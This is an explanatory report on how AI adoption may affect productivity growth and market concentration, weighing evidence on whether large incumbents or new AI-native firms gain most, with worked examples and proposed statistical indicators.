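Narayanan and Kapoor said the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025", in contrast to AI 2027, which describes a scenario of very rapid change. They expect many more people to use AI over the next few years, but they think most firms will keep their present jobs and procedures and national productivity growth will change little. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. The doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic is a step in that direction, though people still direct the research there.

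People who expect fast change predict that agents will soon do most computer-based work reliably and that firms will reorganize within years. If they are right, productivity growth should rise well above its recent rate before 2030. Their view doesn't require much of this to be visible yet, because it is mainly about systems more capable than today's.

Current national figures therefore can't settle the dispute. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in May 2026 that average economic growth and unemployment below 5 percent fit the slow view. The same figures also fit the early years of a faster transition. Esposito and Zhang find that employment data through early 2026 rule out a sudden large effect, but are consistent with either an improvement spreading over seven years or no effect at all.

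Reorganization seems more likely to happen at two speeds than to follow either extreme. Software companies have already changed how they work, while regulated and physical work faces many of the limits that slowed earlier technologies. Suppose half of the 45-point rise in reorganized firms' share takes eight years and the other half takes 30. AI would then add about 1.1 points a year to growth for the first eight years and about 0.2 points a year after that. A forecast based only on the first few years would be too optimistic about later growth.

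The share of the economy in reorganized firms would be a better early sign than the adoption rate. If it rose evenly, it would gain about 17 percentage points in three years on the eight-year course and 4.5 on the 30-year course. The closest available figure is the 3 percent of American firms that had built new workflows for AI by early 2026. To measure the share itself, the Census Bureau would need to ask firms how large each change was and weight the answers by output.

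## Which firms gain, and whether the gains concentrate

If AI raises output only after a firm reorganizes, the firms that can reorganize most easily will gain most. Economists have made two opposite predictions about which firms those are. The first is that reorganizing takes organization capital, which is scarce, hard to copy and held mostly by large firms. AI would then widen the lead of large firms and increase their market share. The second is that old routines are the main obstacle. New firms have none to give up, so they would gain at the expense of established ones.

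### Productivity gaps and market share

"Pulling ahead" can mean a wider gap in productivity or a larger share of sales, and one can change without the other. Suppose an industry has ten firms with 100 workers each, and the most productive firm produces 130 units per worker while the others produce 100.

| | Best firm's output per worker, relative to the others | Best firm's share of output |
|---|---|---|
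| At the start | 1.3 | 13% |
| The best firm improves to 160 units per worker | 1.6 | 15% |
| Instead, the best firm grows to 400 workers and the others shrink to 600 in total | 1.3 | 46% |
| The others then catch up to 130 units per worker | 1.0 | 40% |

In the second row, productivity dispersion rises a great deal but concentration barely changes. In the third row, concentration more than triples while dispersion stays the same. By the last row, the productivity gap has closed, but one firm still has 40 percent of the market.

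Gaps between countries or industries can widen without any industry becoming more concentrated. This would happen between the United States and Germany, for example, if every American firm gained more from AI than every German one. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, expected productivity gains differed by country. They were also larger in information, communications and administrative support than in other industries, and larger at big firms than at small ones. AI use was higher at large firms but lower at old ones, which gives some support to each prediction.

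### The case for large firms

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) explains how a few very productive firms can come to dominate an industry. When customers can compare prices more easily, they move to the firms that offer the best value, so a modest lead in productivity can bring a large gain in market share. A technology with a high fixed cost has a similar effect, because a large firm can spread that cost over more sales. Walmart, for example, invested heavily in systems for tracking deliveries and inventory that smaller retailers probably could not have afforded.

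In US census data from 1982 to 2012, the four largest firms' share of sales in the average retail industry rose by 2.3 percentage points every five years, or about 14 points over the period. The increase was about 6 points in manufacturing and between 4 and 5 points in services and wholesale trade. Sales became more concentrated than employment, so the leading firms were serving more customers without hiring in proportion.

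Workers' share of an industry's income can fall as a result. In the model, wages make up a share α/m of a firm's value added (its sales minus the materials and services it buys). α reflects how much production depends on labor, and m is the markup, the price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If α is 0.7, an ordinary firm with a markup of 1.1 pays 64 percent of its value added to workers, and a superstar with a markup of 1.4 pays 50 percent. If the superstar grows from 20 to 50 percent of the industry's value added, the industry's labor share falls from 61 to 57 percent, even though each firm still pays workers the same share of its value added.

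Weak antitrust enforcement could also have let large firms take over their markets. Autor and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators were stricter, and because productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. But these are correlations, and national concentration can rise even when local shoppers gain a choice, such as when a chain opens a shop in a new town.

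The economist James Bessen attributes most of the rise in industry concentration to software that firms build for their own use. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen 2020) reports that firms were spending about $250 billion a year on such software and that the four largest firms in each industry benefited most from it. A small retailer can buy the same word processor as Walmart but not Walmart's inventory system. Bessen (2018) therefore took the growing dominance of large firms as a sign that technical knowledge was spreading more slowly. He also estimated, as quoted by EnterpriseAM, that the chance of a top-four firm losing its place within four years fell from over 20 percent to around 10 percent.

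A rival with the same software would still need people and routines that could use it. *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2021) uses the term digital capital for the part of organization capital that makes IT useful, such as training and new business processes. Competitors can't buy this capital from another firm, so they have to spend time and money building their own.

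"Digital Capital and Superstar Firms" estimates the digital capital of American firms between 1990 and 2016 from their share prices and the LinkedIn profiles of their IT workers. Unlike most earlier research, it separates the quantity of digital capital from its price, because a stock market boom can raise the value of a firm's know-how without adding to it. The top tenth of firms by market value accounted for most of the growth in quantity, and they also pulled ahead of other firms in digital capital per employee. A firm's digital capital best predicted its productivity about three years later.

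This method is partly circular because it uses market value both to define superstars and to infer their digital capital. If investors overvalued a firm, it could wrongly appear to be a superstar with a lot of digital capital. The link with later productivity is better evidence, although investors may have foreseen gains that came from something else.

A lead in digital capital may also be short-lived. The earlier version of the study, *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (2019), found that digital capital seemed to be losing value faster as AI spread. As a hypothetical example, digital capital that loses 15 percent of its value a year would lose half in about four years, but at 30 percent a year that would take only about two.

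These studies deal mainly with ordinary IT. The 2024 study by Babina and colleagues is about AI, but its data run from 2010 to 2018, before generative AI. When a company's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its sales grew an extra 19.5 percent and its employment an extra 18.1 percent over the eight years. The link was much stronger among companies that were already large. Total sales also grew faster in industries that invested more in AI, so the companies' gains did not come only from taking customers from rivals in the same industry.

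In industries with one standard deviation more growth in AI investment, the largest firm's market share rose by an extra 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The lower figure, which allows for differences in industry size and wages, is only weakly significant. Companies that invested in AI had not become more productive, so concentration rose without a wider productivity gap, as in the example where the best firm grew to 400 workers.

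### A weaker link since 2019

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) repeated this test using job advertisements for AI skills and added a later period. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose 8 percentage points more in industries with one standard deviation more growth in AI hiring. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate is several times larger than Babina and colleagues' estimate, perhaps because it covers 88 industries instead of 275, so its exact size is doubtful. But the fall between the two periods is too large to be due to chance alone.

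The paper, still an incomplete draft, explains the change with a model in which each firm must pay a fixed cost to use AI. At first only large firms find this worthwhile. As AI becomes cheaper, their costs fall and they take market share from other firms, but some smaller firms also adopt AI and win customers back. In the model, concentration starts to fall once about 15 percent of firms use AI. About 18 percent of American firms were using it in the winter of 2025–26, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further.

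Their forecast depends heavily on what counts as using AI. The fixed cost in the model covers things like restructuring production and training employees, and most of the 18 percent had done neither. If the model applies instead to the 3 percent or so that had built new workflows, the economy may still be in the stage when concentration rises. The researchers would have to refit the model to the new figure to find out, and refitting could also move the turning point.

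In both periods, markups grew faster in industries with more AI hiring, by an extra 4 to 5 percent for each standard deviation of AI hiring. Firms may therefore have kept some of the benefit of AI as profit even when the leaders were no longer gaining market share. However, this measure of markups compares sales with the direct cost of goods sold, so it would also rise if a firm replaced production workers with software that it counted as overhead.

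The OECD working paper *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant link between adopting non-generative AI and market power. But markups grew faster at firms that patented AI inventions, particularly in information and communications technology, where firms sell AI. Babina reports larger productivity gains at companies that started with less organization capital, which is hard to reconcile with the first prediction, at least among large listed companies.

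### The case for new firms

Some of the earlier cases support the second prediction. Newcomers replaced badly built cotton mills in France, and old American plants lost the most when they adopted industrial AI. The evidence from electrification is less clear, since large firms raised output per worker early in some places while small firms multiplied in others.

*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed nearly 95,000 American startups that began between 2018 and 2021. The researchers estimated each startup's exposure, the share of its tasks that generative AI could affect, from its employees' occupations just before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the more exposed startups cut staff, mainly junior employees, and sold more per employee. Sales per employee rose by about 25 percent at a startup with all its tasks exposed, but average exposure was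 31 percent, which implies a gain of about 7 percent at a typical startup. The researchers had sales figures for fewer than half of the startups, and they acknowledge that each of their performance measures is noisy.

After ChatGPT's release, about 6 percent more startups formed in the half of markets (combinations of industry and state) with more exposure. Investors with a history in exposed markets made about 8 percent more first investments, each about 12 percent smaller, which suggests that starting a company had become cheaper. But the new startups had fewer employees, and the total number of active startups rose by only about 1 percent. That increase is too small to threaten many established firms, although the data end in February 2025, before most of today's AI agents were available.

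Gupta and colleagues also found that employment fell by about 12 percent in fully exposed firms up to five years old, compared with about 3 percent in the largest firms over 25 years old. If job cuts are a sign of reorganization, young firms have reorganized faster. But they may not have taken any customers from older firms.

Firms founded around AI should provide a clearer test. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026), by two of the researchers behind the startup experiment, compares such startups with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms had 25 percent fewer employees and proportionally fewer managers, but investors valued them about as highly. They had also raised roughly 20 percent more capital per employee, according to Fortune (2026). Valuations reflect hopes of future profit, so they do not show that these firms produce more per worker now. Kim and Koning also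 find that these firms manage with small teams in large part by building AI into their products, more than by adding AI tools to existing workflows. Their advantage may come partly from a new kind of product, then, and not from a lack of old routines.

In data from Amazon, which sells computing services to startups, AI-native startups reported average revenue growth of 156 percent a year, compared with 65 percent for startups overall. Of the AI-native startups, 55 percent had revenue of more than $400,000 per employee. The startups in the study by Gupta and colleagues averaged only about $62,000, so Amazon's figures probably describe an unusually successful group. Amazon's figures also do not subtract what the startups spend on computing, which can be a large cost for a firm that sells AI.

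None of these sources gives market shares, and even very fast growth takes time to affect them. A startup with 0.1 percent of a market that stays the same size would have only 1.7 percent after three years of growth at 156 percent. It might not stay independent that long, since *Competition in the age of AI* reports that large incumbents often buy AI startups. If one did, the startup's growth would count as the incumbent's.

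Entrants that stay independent can become the next superstars. In February 2020, the five most valuable companies in the S&P 500 were Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple, and three were less than 30 years old. So the second prediction may describe the early years of a technology, while the first may describe its later years.

### How organizational knowledge spreads

No firm, large or new, can keep an advantage for long if others can easily copy how it works. In the 2000s, copying seems to have been slow. The consultancy EY cites OECD research in which labor productivity grew by 35 percent at the most productive firms between 2001 and 2009 but by only 5 percent at the rest. The gap between the two groups therefore widened by about 29 percent.

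People who change jobs take some knowledge with them, as English engineers did when they helped build cotton mills around Toulouse. An employee who has redesigned one insurer's claims process can explain it to another insurer. But the new employer also needs staff who have learned to work together in the new way and managers willing to change people's jobs. Consultants see more firms than any single employee, so they can spread a practice faster. For the same reason, the practices they sell are unlikely to give any one client a lasting lead. There is little evidence yet on how quickly job changes or consultants spread new ways of working with AI.

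Software vendors probably reach the most firms. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) found that most of the small and medium-sized businesses surveyed used off-the-shelf AI products. When a vendor finds a better way to process invoices, it can build this into its product and sell it to every customer. Off-the-shelf software therefore works against concentration, unlike the proprietary systems that Bessen studied, although vendors cannot redesign jobs at the firms that buy it.

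AI can also supply skills directly. The OECD suggests that generative AI may let small teams do work that used to require larger, more skilled ones, but it also warns of a growing divide between firms that use AI and those that do not. Customers of the same model get much the same general knowledge, though not a leading firm's unpublished methods.

If good practice spreads quickly, most of the gain goes to customers. Suppose every firm in an industry spends $100, nearly all of it on labor, to make a product that sells for about $100. One firm reorganizes around AI and cuts its cost to $80. It can charge $99, win customers from its rivals and keep $19 on each sale. Once the rivals have copied it, they undercut one another until the price is close to $80. Workers now produce 25 percent more than before, but each product sells for 20 percent less, so revenue per worker returns to its original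 level. A study that measured productivity by revenue, without adjusting for the lower price, would show no gain from AI.

When other firms copy quickly, the first firm earns its $19 for only a short time and so has less reason to experiment. The companies that supply AI could also keep part of the gain by charging more. In another report, the OECD finds that prices for AI models have fallen and that developers have repeatedly challenged one another for the technical lead, which limits how much any supplier can charge. It still sees serious risks to competition among suppliers.

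### Signs to look for

The two predictions, and the possibility that firms copy one another quickly, should have different effects on four measures.

| | Large firms keep their advantage | New firms overtake old ones | Firms copy each other quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gaps | Widen, with large firms ahead | Widen, with young firms ahead | Widen briefly, then narrow |
| Four largest firms' share of sales | Rises | Falls, at least at first | Changes little |
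| Turnover among the four largest | Falls | Rises | Unclear |
| Prices | Fall less than costs | Fall where entrants compete | Fall about as much as costs |

Adoption rates are a poor guide to which firms gain from AI, because large firms and young firms both report more use of it than others. The Census Bureau could learn more by linking firms' answers to its question about new workflows with their age, sales and prices, and following the same firms for several years. It could then see whether reorganized firms grew faster than firms that had only bought AI tools, and whether the reorganized firms were mostly large or mostly young. It would need to count acquisitions separately, because otherwise a large firm that bought successful startups would seem to have grown through its own reorganization. Researchers could compare countries only if other statistical offices asked the same questions.

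Figures on concentration will take longer, because the most complete ones come from the US Economic Census, which takes place every five years. The last census covered 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month, so the 2027 census will be the first to show market shares after generative AI came into wide use.
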